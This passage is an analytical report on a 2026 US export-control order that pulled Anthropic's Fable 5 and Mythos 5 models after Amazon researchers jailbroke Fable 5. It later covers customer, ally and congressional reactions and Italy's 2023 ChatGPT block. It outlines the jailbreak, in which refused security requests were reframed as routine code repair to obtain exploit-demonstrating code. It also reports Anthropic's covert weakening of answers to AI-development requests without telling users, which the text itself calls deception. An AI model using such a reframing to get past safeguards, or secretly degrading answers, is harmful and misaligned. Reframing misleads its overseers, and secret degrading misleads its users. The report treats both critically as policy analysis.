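Officials could base most of their argument on Anthropic's own statements. At the launch, a company spokesperson told the news site Semafor that Fable and Mythos differed only in what the safeguards would allow, and that Fable 5 without them "would be exceptionally strong at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities" (*Anthropic releases guardrailed version of Mythos for public use*). Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), warned that misuse of an unprotected Fable 5 could cause "serious damage". Two days later Amazon reported a way past the safeguards, which was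 an emergency if they were all that separated a consumer product from a model too dangerous to release.

David Sacks, the presidential adviser, made this case in a post on 13 June, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises. Sacks said that a partner whom both the company and the government trusted had found a jailbreak of the guardrails between Fable and the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei declined. According to Sacks, the government then acted "reluctantly" and would lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the flaw. Reece (2026) quotes him calling what the administration asked for "a reasonable safety request" and Anthropic's reaction "very much at odds" with its image as a safety-minded company. Sacks said this was what he believed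 after talking to people inside and outside government, so his account is second-hand.

Lutnick gave a different reason in his letter, which was his fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that officials also suspected a China-linked group had already accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access when the two discussed the jailbreak.

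A couple of weeks before the order, the White House threatened export controls after learning that a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic described the entity as a global telecom company and said that Anthropic had cut it off without needing a threat. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, relays reporting by The Verge that the suspicion in June was a confused memory of this earlier incident.

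The two concerns can overlap, because a foreign intelligence service could also use a jailbreak, but the remedies differ. A better classifier deals with a jailbreak, while leaking access calls for stricter vetting of customers. Worry about China also explains better than the jailbreak does why the order covered Mythos 5. Anthropic supplied that model only to selected partners and had already lifted some of its safeguards for them, so a way around Fable's safeguards gave them little they didn't already have.

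In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said (S&P Global, 2026). He said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre.

Government testers had attacked Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and their work had led to no objection. Amazon's finding was new, and the letter came only about a day after Jassy's conversation with Bessent. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once the problem clearly needed attention. The record does not show whether it ran them before or after the letter. The timing is important because tests done afterwards could justify keeping the order but not issuing it.

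Even so, officials had good reason to take a modest demonstration seriously. A technique that works on an easy problem may also work on a hard one, and on 12 June nobody outside Anthropic and Amazon could have known much about how well this one worked on harder problems. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not reach the bar Mythos had set. On that view, what Fable 5 could do for an attacker who pushed the technique further matters far more than the fact that a weaker model could have done what Amazon got Fable 5 to do.

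### What Anthropic's tests found

Amazon's researchers gave the models code containing known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a request that was openly about security but complied when the researchers framed much the same task as ordinary repair work. Katie Moussouris, an outside security expert to whom Anthropic showed the researchers' paper, writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers then took the output through several manual steps to produce scripts that test whether a repair works. Anthropic later described one result more alarmingly, as code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw. Both descriptions could fit the same code, because one way to test a repair is to try to trigger the original flaw.

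Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models, with these results by its own account.

| What Fable 5 did in Amazon's report | Other models that matched it |
|---|---|
| Identified a number of software flaws | Many weaker models, among them GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Produced a demonstration exploiting one flaw | Every model Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |

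Kimi K2.7 comes from a Chinese company, so no order to Anthropic could have kept it from a foreign attacker. Switching off Fable 5 therefore removed almost none of the help available to attackers for the tasks in the report. This resembles the illustrative case with the higher threshold for a halt, where other models already give attackers 90% of the same help.

However, testers cannot measure what the best model adds by using a task that every model can do. The experiment that thezvi proposes would be more informative. Testers would take real, unrepaired code in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that weaker models could not, and see whether the technique got Fable 5 to do the same. The government's alarm would be justified if Fable 5 succeeded, but not if it did no better than GPT-5.5.

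Anthropic states that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which leaves a margin around the dangerous ones, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique only unblocked requests within this margin. This is plausible and fits the kind of work the researchers asked for. But Anthropic's published comparison covers only the flaws described in Amazon's report, not harder targets, so it is good evidence that the demonstration was harmless and weaker evidence that the technique itself was.

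The same explanation undercuts Moussouris's and thezvi's claim that there was no bypass at all. Anthropic had meant to block this behaviour out of caution, and the researchers obtained it by rewording their request, which is a jailbreak, even if a minor one.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it reports blocks the specific technique in more than 99% of cases. In the few that get through, it expects the model's answers to lack the detail an attacker would need. The figure covers only the known technique, not future variations. The new classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often than before, though Anthropic doesn't say how much more often. Moussouris had written in June that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She seems to have been too pessimistic about the fix but right about its effect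 on defenders. The fix Sacks had asked for turned out to be possible, but it took longer than 90 minutes.

CAISI's opinion of the safeguards would carry more weight than either side's. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new versions and agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". According to the US official who spoke to Axios, CAISI and the NSA told Anthropic that its first round of changes was not good enough. Both statements can be true, since safeguards that are very strong overall can still have one flaw that needs fixing. But the public never heard CAISI's verdict from CAISI itself, only the parts that the company and an anonymous official each chose to pass on because they suited their side.

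### Approval, refusal and the people in between

Accounts differ on whether the government approved the release or merely did not object to it. A person close to the company told Reuters that Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government and received its approval to deploy it. A source close to the company told Axios only that Anthropic had notified the government several times about the date and that nobody objected. The difference matters because a government that had approved the release would have reversed its own decision within three days, rather than only missed a chance to intervene. No official has produced a record of an objection. No formal approval procedure existed yet, and agencies were still building the voluntary testing framework that an executive order of 2 June had called for. Administration officials accused Anthropic of failing to "honor" that order but did not explain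 what the company should have done differently before the launch.

Accounts also conflict over whether Anthropic refused to act. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's initial position was that it would do nothing because the issue was not real. The source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem. Demir (2026) quotes a source on the company's side who said that Anthropic had immediately asked exactly what the threat was so that it could fix it.

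These versions conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic did not take the models down when the government first asked. In the same conversations, it may well have been asking for details while telling officials that the finding was minor, as it also told the public that night. An official who wanted the model offline within 90 minutes would have heard a refusal, while an engineer who wanted to know what to repair would have thought the company was cooperating.

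Few people had seen the evidence they were arguing about. Moussouris wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert to have read Amazon's paper, and acknowledged that colleagues who had signed an open letter against the controls with her had not. Their signatures are therefore evidence of what security professionals think such models are good for, and of how little they trusted the order, but not of what the paper contained. It is also unclear whether Lutnick or Trump read the paper or heard a summary of it. Thezvi thinks the finding lost its context when an executive passed it to a politician.

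Moussouris was an important witness, so her independence became part of the dispute. Anthropic chose her and gave her the paper privately. She told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, and helped design government programmes for reporting software flaws. She also spent years renegotiating an international export-control agreement whose broad wording had covered defensive security work, so she already had a settled opinion about such controls.

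The administration objected to her politics. A source told Axios that officials saw her as a "radical Democrat". Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, took this to suggest that her involvement might have helped provoke the order, whereas Axios had reported that the row came after the models went offline. Both reports could be accurate if Anthropic showed her the paper beforehand and officials learned of it only when she spoke publicly.

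Her political views did not affect what the researchers typed or what the model produced, and Anthropic's later account matches hers on most points. The more serious weakness is that one party to the dispute chose the only outside reader. The public would have had much better reason to believe the result if the government had chosen a second expert to read the same paper, or if both sides had agreed on one.

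Amazon stood to lose from the shutdown as an investor in Anthropic and a seller of its models, but it could also gain because it develops its own AI models. These conflicting incentives make its motives hard to read and give little reason to doubt the finding. It is also unclear what Amazon did. Its spokesperson said that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks, but declined to discuss any conversation. An anonymous source told thezvi that the White House had asked Amazon to test Fable 5, while WIRED heard that the company routinely tests models that run on its systems. The Financial Times reported that Jassy had raised concerns about frontier models in general, not Anthropic's specifically. If Fortune and the Financial Times are right about his emphasis, the government acted against one company in response to a warning about the whole industry.

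### Anthropic's conduct

Anthropic had done much to create the fear that officials acted on. It had withheld Mythos Preview as too dangerous, and at the launch it advertised Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. After the order, it argued that Fable 5's safeguards made its risks "comparable to the risks of existing models". These claims are consistent, because the alarming ones describe the model without its safeguards and the reassuring one describes it with them. But Anthropic, which had confidentially filed to go public at the start of June, benefited from both kinds of claim, because the product sounded powerful and still safe enough to sell. A sceptic could reasonably discount either kind, or both.

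The public also heard a stronger claim about the safeguards than Anthropic had made. According to Help Net Security, the company had said that more than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak. Semafor reported at launch that hackers had tried to get past the safeguards and that none had succeeded. Someone who remembered the broader claim would have felt misled a few days later, even though Anthropic's narrower one still held.

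A separate controversy gave people a better reason to doubt the company's openness. Within hours of the launch, AI researchers found a paragraph about requests for help with cutting-edge AI development in Fable 5's 319-page safety document. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that when the system detected such a request, it deliberately weakened the model's answer without telling the user. For cybersecurity and biology requests, by contrast, users saw a notice that a weaker model was responding. Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic and defended them as a way to avoid helping the developers most willing to break its terms.

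The criticism came from people who usually disagree with one another. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called the practice appalling. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that this "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. The next day Anthropic apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff", and said it would make the limits visible.

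The company had disclosed the practice, though only people who read the whole document would have seen it, and it reversed course quickly. Still, the practice counts as deception under O'Neill's distinction between secrecy and deception, because a weakened answer that looks like the model's best effort misleads users about what they are getting, whereas a refusal only keeps something from them. Two days after apologising for this, the company asked the same researchers to accept its account of a jailbreak whose details they could not see.

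Some of Anthropic's sympathisers also criticise how it handled the demand on 12 June. Thezvi considers the government's claim baseless but argues that the company should have taken Fable 5 down anyway and contested the claim afterwards. His reasons are mainly practical, since defying a government with this much power over a company is dangerous. There is also a safety argument, because Anthropic could not be sure in the first hours that the government had no worse evidence than the report the company had seen, and a pause of a day or two would have done far less harm than 19 days offline.

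A company that withdraws a product after one unexplained phone call invites more such calls, including from officials with worse motives. But Anthropic could have announced a voluntary pause with a fixed end and published its reasons for doubting the claim. That would have preserved most of the principle and taken away Sacks's strongest argument. Anthropic has since promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to give it early access to the safeguards as well as the models.

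The controversy over hidden limits also makes it hard to measure how the order affected trust in Anthropic. It broke three days before the shutdown, among the developers and researchers most likely to have an opinion about the company, so either event could have caused any fall in their confidence during June. Confidence could also have risen among people who admired the company for standing up to the administration, with which it had already clashed over military uses of its models. A single before-and-after comparison could not separate these effects.

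### The order against the six tests

On the six questions about notice, thresholds, reasons, evidence, reply and review, the order does badly.

| Test | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Failed | 90 minutes by the company's account, some hours by an official's |
| Threshold set beforehand | Failed | Officials described a bar at the level of Mythos only after the order |
| Specific reasons | Mostly failed | Lutnick named foreign military intelligence use; Anthropic says he gave no specifics |
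| Access to the evidence | Failed at first, later met | Verbal evidence on the day, then a joint review of Amazon's report |
| Chance to reply | Partly met | Amodei spoke to Lutnick that night, and technical talks followed |
| Review date | Failed | The controls applied "until further notice" |

Urgency might excuse the short notice, but not the government's failure to set a threshold for withdrawal in advance. It had known since April what a Mythos-class model could do and knew in advance when Fable 5 would launch, so it had weeks to tell Anthropic what sort of finding would lead to the model's withdrawal. Officials also didn't agree afterwards on the conditions for restoring it. Sacks wanted the jailbreak fixed, while a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested a condition that no engineer could test. The source told Axios that, since perfect resistance to jailbreaks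 might be impossible, the answer could be a change of attitude after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy".

Whether the government gave adequate reasons is harder to judge. The letter was more specific than the phrase "national security" alone, because it identified a type of user and several countries. But it did not explain why such use was likely or how the risk related to the jailbreak, and a company cannot easily dispute a risk without knowing the grounds for it. The public learned what the letter said only because reporters saw a copy. Duncan (2026) reported in The Washington Post that nearly a week after the shutdown, the government had still given no official explanation.

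Anthropic had more opportunity to reply than its first statement suggested. That same evening, its chief executive could reach the cabinet member who had signed the order, and its engineers were soon meeting with government specialists. Those talks led to the models' return. But the access was informal, with no deadline and no independent person to decide between the two sides. It depended on a cabinet secretary returning the chief executive's calls, and a smaller developer might have waited much longer.

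Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, put much the same questions to Lutnick on 18 June. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether the capability was unique to one model and whether the department had tested all models against the same standard. They also asked whether Anthropic had received the factual basis for the concern and a chance to remedy it, and what criteria would end the restriction. They offered to hear the answers in a classified session, so Lutnick could answer without making dangerous details public.

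In his July testimony, Kessler confirmed that the order had gone through no interagency review and maintained that none was necessary. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that he also described the order as a step towards objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models. He may be right, since an improvised decision can prompt a government to write better rules, but his description also amounts to an admission that such standards did not exist when Lutnick acted.

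Kessler added that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the voluntary route. Fear of those tools could make developers test more carefully with the government before a launch. It could also make a company hesitate to report a finding like Amazon's, whether about a partner's model or its own, which is the risk when a regulator reliably punishes bad news. The June case is consistent with either prediction. Because the order fell short on nearly every test at once, the case cannot show whether an explanation, a hearing or an expiry date would have done the most to preserve trust.

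## How companies, customers and allied governments responded to the withdrawal

Anthropic's customers mostly kept paying it after the June 2026 order, even though many people said the order had shaken their confidence in American AI. Spending is usually better evidence of trust than statements, because switching suppliers costs money and complaining doesn't. But a company may keep using a product it distrusts if it can't find a better one.

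### What customers did

Ramp, a US company that handles card and invoice payments for businesses, publishes a monthly index of how many of its customers pay each AI developer. Willison puts the sample at 70,000 companies. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* gives Anthropic's share for April, before the order. The later figures come from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* and *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. The June figure is calculated from the rise reported for July.

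| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Average change per month |
|---|---|---|
| April | 34.4% | |
| June | 42.4% | +4.0 points |
| July | 43.5% | +1.1 points |
| August | 43.8% | +0.3 points |

Customers did not leave Anthropic in large numbers, but its growth slowed a great deal, and worry about another shutdown may have contributed. OpenAI also underperformed in July and August, which points to a general slowdown more than a flight from Anthropic. That inference is weaker than it looks because the US government was restricting OpenAI's newest model by late June, which left customers who feared government intervention little reason to switch to OpenAI.

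The index would also miss some of the most likely reactions. It counts which companies pay a developer, not how much they spend, so a business that kept its Claude subscription but moved its most important work elsewhere would look the same as before. Anthropic kept all its other models running during the order, which gave customers a reason to keep paying. Ramp's customers are also mostly American, while the text of the order was about foreigners, so the index would hardly reflect departures by foreign companies, which had more reason to leave.

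Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the order, and then rebounded, according to *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*, a Financial Times article reposted on the Link mailing list. Some of that loss had nothing to do with trust, because customers couldn't buy a model that was switched off. Growth slowed again in the third quarter, to about 45% over three months. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, says this was because users disliked several of Anthropic's models, OpenAI's models were impressive and Fable's data retention rules put people off, and doesn't list the June order among the causes.

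Businesses were slow to take up Fable 5 even after it came back. Anthropic's own Opus 5, a smaller and cheaper model released in late July, soon overtook it in business spending, and Willison thinks Ramp's July figures support the idea that price held Fable back. The spending data also fit another possible explanation, that companies were wary of building products on a model that had been withdrawn three days after its launch. If so, Opus 5 was an easy hedge, because the order had never covered Anthropic's less powerful models.

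Leaving a supplier altogether is much harder. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports the October results of a VentureBeat survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the previous 12 months, 47% of respondents' companies had replaced the model in a working AI system. Of those, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, 36% needed more than a month, and only 13% found it almost effortless. After the switch, 45% either had to rework the application because performance dropped or went back to the old model.

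The survey didn't cover companies' reasons for switching, so it can't show an effect of the order, but it does give some evidence of how disruptive a halt can be. Customers who lose a model overnight usually can't replace it well that quickly. A regulator weighing the harm a halt might prevent against the disruption it would cause should count those weeks of work. Customer loyalty is also a poor measure of trust, because some of the companies that stayed with Anthropic were probably just avoiding the work of switching.

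Many large companies already used several AI suppliers before June. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* describes an earlier survey of 100 chief information officers by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. In that survey, 81% of companies used three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year before. A company with several AI suppliers in late 2026 may therefore have had them before the order.

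The same caution applies to open-weight models, which a company can download and run on its own machines. In November the consulting firm Capgemini found that nearly six in ten executives at large companies planned to use more of them (Marchandon, *Most large firms plan higher open-weight AI use to cap bills*). Only 259 of the executives answered that question (EconoTimes, *58% of Executives Asked About Model Portfolios Expect More Open-Weight AI Use*, 2026). Their motive seems to be saving money, since open-weight models cost 87% less on average for the same amount of text and many AI budgets had overrun. Nobody can switch off a downloaded model remotely, so these companies would also get some protection against a future order, whether or not they wanted it.

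Direct evidence that companies changed their plans because of the June suspension is anecdotal, and it comes from firms that sell things worried customers might buy. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security told IT Brew, in *Should companies plan to switch AI models?*, that many clients were now "planning better than what they ever did". *The Off Switch*, from the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka, advised companies to list the work that depends on one model and confirm that an alternative exists. In September, Michael Pelosi, an executive at the Canadian AI developer Cohere, was still citing the suspension as a warning against relying on a single provider, according to Dunham (2026), in *The case for keeping your AI options open*.

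Chamberlain Hrdlicka also points out that Anthropic could have cut off far fewer people if it had collected its users' nationality. Developers who expect more orders like this one now have a reason to ask customers for their passports, but doing so could make customers trust them less on privacy.

### Investors and rival developers

The first market reaction was small. FeedBagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown* reports the fall in a traded contract tied to the value of Anthropic's shares, which were not yet publicly traded. Traders had only about $8.6 million in open positions, so the price reflects the views of very few people. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 include a charge of about $72 billion, mostly because its rising value made the notes it had sold to investors more expensive to honour. That half-year ended on the day Lutnick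 lifted the controls, but more than five of its six months came before the order, so the accounts are weak evidence about June.

Semafor reported in June that Anthropic's upcoming share sale, at a valuation near $1 trillion, was adding to the pressure on the company, whose staff had flocked to Washington to deal with the export controls. It also said that most of Anthropic's earlier fights with the White House had improved its standing with the engineers it wanted to hire.

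By October, Anthropic had included the order in its formal warnings to investors. In the prospectus described by Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), the company recounts the June restrictions, says similar actions could happen again and warns of "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome. Companies try to list every risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and this one has about 94 pages of them. The warning therefore shows that the company thought a repeat was possible, but not that investors were alarmed.

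A more specific warning is that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, links this warning to a separate dispute over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. That dispute was still in court in the autumn, while the export controls had lasted less than three weeks. If political risk lowers Anthropic's share price in the long term, that is probably due more to the Pentagon dispute than to the Fable order.

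Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that developers and their customers were concerned about how willing the government was to intervene. Few said so in public. In late June, industry representatives told Politico that they were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it imposed export controls on them too, and an adviser to several leading developers said that they were "walking on eggshells", according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

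This makes public statements a biased sample of companies' views. A company would complain less if it feared the government than if it trusted the government to take criticism well, so the silence of other developers in June can't count as approval. Companies also seem unlikely to report flaws in their own models if they are afraid to ask what the policy is.

### Allied governments

The order cut off allies along with adversaries. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "baffling" that an administration loosening controls on advanced chips for China would deny Anthropic's models to friendly governments. Many of those governments were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

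The essay compares the order with a presidential memorandum from a week earlier, which told US national security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system their personnel depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The US government then made Anthropic disable a system that US allies depended on, without those allies' knowledge and approval. Since US policy already reflected the same fear, allied fears are hard to dismiss as anti-American posturing.

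Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister running for president, wrote that a country relying on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Just Security reports similar fears among British and European political leaders but quotes only Retailleau, who has an electoral incentive to voice them. The G7 countries met in France within days of the order. Mark Scott of Tech Policy Press expected dependence on American technology to underlie the talks, because allies feared that US companies would put the White House's aims ahead of the allies' own. He made that forecast as the summit began, so it does not establish what the leaders said to one another.

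After the controls ended, Elly Rostoum argued in a piece for CEPA, a transatlantic relations think tank, that the United States had shown it could use access to AI as a lever of foreign policy, immediately and without meaningful recourse. Restoring access doesn't refute this, because her claim is about what the government can do. Even an ally that thought Lutnick's motives were entirely good would have learned that a letter from him on a Friday afternoon could cut off access.

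The push for independent AI is older than the order. Just Security describes tensions over "tech sovereignty" as already at boiling point, with policymakers from Canada to Europe taking steps to rely less on American technology and build alternatives. In mid-June Asianet Newsable wrote that Europe was reviving its call for sovereign AI, suggesting that the call was not new. New European or Canadian spending after June therefore doesn't by itself show lost trust. Stronger evidence would be a contract or budget that named the cut-off as its reason, or an existing plan that suddenly grew. Britain's extra funding in October for guarding against the risks of AI doesn't qualify, because a government might fund that whether or not it trusted Washington.

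Allies also can't act on their distrust quickly. Building a competitive model takes far longer than the 19 days that Fable 5 was unavailable, and the Chinese alternatives raise security concerns. A government could sensibly keep buying American models for years while preparing to do without them. Its purchases in late 2026 would then look like trust, even though it was relying on the United States only for lack of a better option.

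### The security experts' letter

On 14 June, two days after the order, security professionals published an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, at freefable.org. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised it. SC Media counted 126 signatures, including at least 26 from current or former chief security officers and 21 from chief executives. The signatories included the head of the security company Sophos, a principal engineer at Google and a former chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency. By 16 June the letter had nearly 150 signatures, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

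The letter's signatories asked the government to lift the controls. They also asked that any future rules be based on scientific evidence and a democratic process, be enforced fairly and transparently, and restrict no more than public safety required. They argued that models of the Mythos class are "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that the reported jailbreak only allowed a security review of code, which they did not regard as an attack. Chris Wysopal, a signatory and co-founder of the security company Veracode, told Fortune (2026) that the normal response to a jailbreak is to tell the company and let it fix the flaw.

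The letter's two main claims are in tension. If other models are nearly as good, attackers lost little when Fable 5 disappeared, but defenders also lost little because they could use the same substitutes. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, complained that the letter's statements "contradict each other". He added that most defenders couldn't use Mythos anyway. Davi Ottenheimer, another security specialist, opposed the order but accused some signatories of playing down an ability they had earlier presented as a threat.

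The letter's supporters have a partial answer. Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of Nozomi Networks, argued that a ban mainly restricts defenders, because attackers ignore rules about which models they may use. His argument holds if attackers can already get models of similar strength, which he told people to assume but did not demonstrate. Stamos went further, telling Axios that the government had set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research". This was an overstatement even then, since the order covered two models and left rivals such as GPT-5.5 available for the same work.

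AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* makes a more careful case. The group, which helped draft the letter, has run public events to break AI models' safeguards, including one in which the US Defense Department took part. It accepts that states may regulate AI companies and agrees with Lutnick that determined attackers can get past safeguards. Like Anthropic, it objects that no large language model could meet a demand for perfect resistance to jailbreaks. Sacks, however, had described a request to fix one particular flaw, which a developer can do.

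Lutnick withdrew the controls 16 days later, meeting the signatories' first request. Anthropic had built its new classifier in the meantime, so the letter's influence cannot be isolated. The request for transparent rules made much less progress, since common standards for reviewing frontier models were still only a plan in July.

### Congress

The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June asked what "principled distinctions" the department drew between models, so that other developers could tell whether they might be next, Duncan reported. The four were unusually well placed to judge his answer. Ted Lieu leads a Democratic commission on AI, and Sam Liccardo, also a Democrat, represents much of Silicon Valley. Of the two Republicans, Jay Obernolte had published his own package of AI rules that month, and party leaders had appointed Scott Franklin to a House task force on AI in 2024.

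*Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Sam Liccardo's office, gives 26 June as the deadline for a reply. Lutnick partly reopened access to Mythos 5 that day, but he was also deep in negotiations with Anthropic, so the shared date is little evidence that the request prompted his decision. Kessler's testimony in July touched on some of the same questions but set out no standard that another company could have checked itself against.

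Two Republicans signed the letter raising these questions about a Republican administration. They asked for the evidence Congress would need to judge the order, without calling it wrong themselves. Their letter was one of the few reactions from June that would have been just as reasonable if the government had turned out to be right.

### The argument in American politics

Supporters of the order, like Sacks, said that the government had tried gentler methods first. The White House called the order "a last resort", according to CEPA. RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026) quoted an official who said that Anthropic had declined a request to pause the release. If that is accurate, it answers part of the complaint about process, because Anthropic could have expected a compulsory pause after it declined.

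Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. On 10 June, Amodei had called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" and described Mythos as the symbol of what frontier models could do to national security. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" and wrote that "one reaps what one sows". Officials could fairly say they had taken Amodei at his word about the danger. But he had asked for tests by an outside body, and Lutnick's letter imposed a licence requirement that was not based on any published test.

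The investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks defended the order, though they had fiercely opposed regulation under President Biden. Japan Today reported that Ball accused them of intellectual dishonesty. Mythos was new evidence about cyberattacks, which could explain why the two men would now accept government control over a model. It is a less convincing reason to accept that control without the published standards they might have demanded from Biden.

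Critics who dislike regulation feared favouritism. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, conceded that Anthropic had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature". He still objected to a system in which "politically unfavored actors" might have to pull their models late on a Friday (R Street Institute, *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*, 2026). He also said the government's supposedly voluntary vetting of new models was "not voluntary at all".

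Critics who want more regulation said much the same. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for it, said such decisions should not be impulsive or subject to "political favoritism". Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a technology think tank, thought a functioning administration would have asked for more tests or stronger safeguards before the release. Those steps might not have caught the problem Amazon found, because the government had tested the safeguards before the release and Amazon's finding came later. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration, blamed poor preparation. He said officials had dismissed the risks for so long that they had not hired the experts they now needed, which left them with an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models.

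In Mayer and colleagues' terms, Khan doubts the government's ability and Thierer doubts its integrity. Hiring more testers would answer Khan, but it would not reassure someone who thinks officials choose their targets for political reasons. Thierer would need to see the same rule applied to a company the administration likes. The pressure on OpenAI later in June to limit GPT-5.6 is some evidence that Anthropic was not the only target, though it also confirmed Thierer's point about voluntary vetting.

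The agreement between the two camps is informative because they started from such different positions. If people had judged the order only by their existing views on regulation, those who wanted more regulation should have welcomed it, but they didn't. Closeness to the administration seems to have predicted support better, though Ball had worked for Trump and still did not support the order. These are a few prominent people whom journalists chose to quote, so their reactions don't show what the public thought.

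The order also seems to have made some companies more favourable to regulation. Politico reported that some technology firms that had bet on Trump's hands-off approach now wanted rules like Biden's. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group that represents some leading AI companies, told the publication that there was a "real need for a formal process". A written rule would let these firms rely less on the judgement of whoever is commerce secretary, so wanting one doesn't necessarily mean they trust regulators more.

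## Earlier government blocks of AI systems in Italy, India, Indonesia and Malaysia

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used an existing legal procedure for stopping a product immediately. It ordered OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI closed ChatGPT to Italian users the next day and reopened it on 28 April. In March 2024 India's IT ministry issued an advisory telling the whole industry to ask permission before releasing certain AI models, but it dropped that demand two weeks later. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children.

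### Italy's emergency order

The Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed the order alone. In the Garante's *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023* (2023), he gave four reasons for it. OpenAI did not tell people that it was collecting their data. It had no proper legal basis for using the data to train its models. ChatGPT's statements about people were not always accurate. And OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its own terms set a minimum of 13. Stanzione concluded that the company was breaching five articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law.

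These reasons were specific enough to dispute, and outsiders could check some of them. Anybody who opened an account could see there was no age check. Other lawyers could argue in public about whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training, since this was a question of law and didn't require access to secret files.

Stanzione did not explain why the matter was too urgent for a normal meeting of the Garante's four-member board. Within days, the Italian lawyer Carlo Blengino (2023) called the missing explanation a bad start that would invite controversy, in a mailing-list discussion of the order. ChatGPT had been public for four months, and the four problems had existed since its launch. A data breach on 20 March, which exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, was the obvious candidate for a sudden trigger. The Garante cited the breach in its public announcement, as AGI's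 *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reported, but the order itself doesn't mention it.

The emergency procedure had a safeguard that the US order of June 2026 lacked. A decision by the president alone loses all effect unless the board ratifies it at its next meeting, which must take place within 30 days. The board met OpenAI's executives by video on 5 April and ratified the order on 8 April, so OpenAI got a hearing before ratification, though not before the order took effect. It could also appeal to a court within 60 days.

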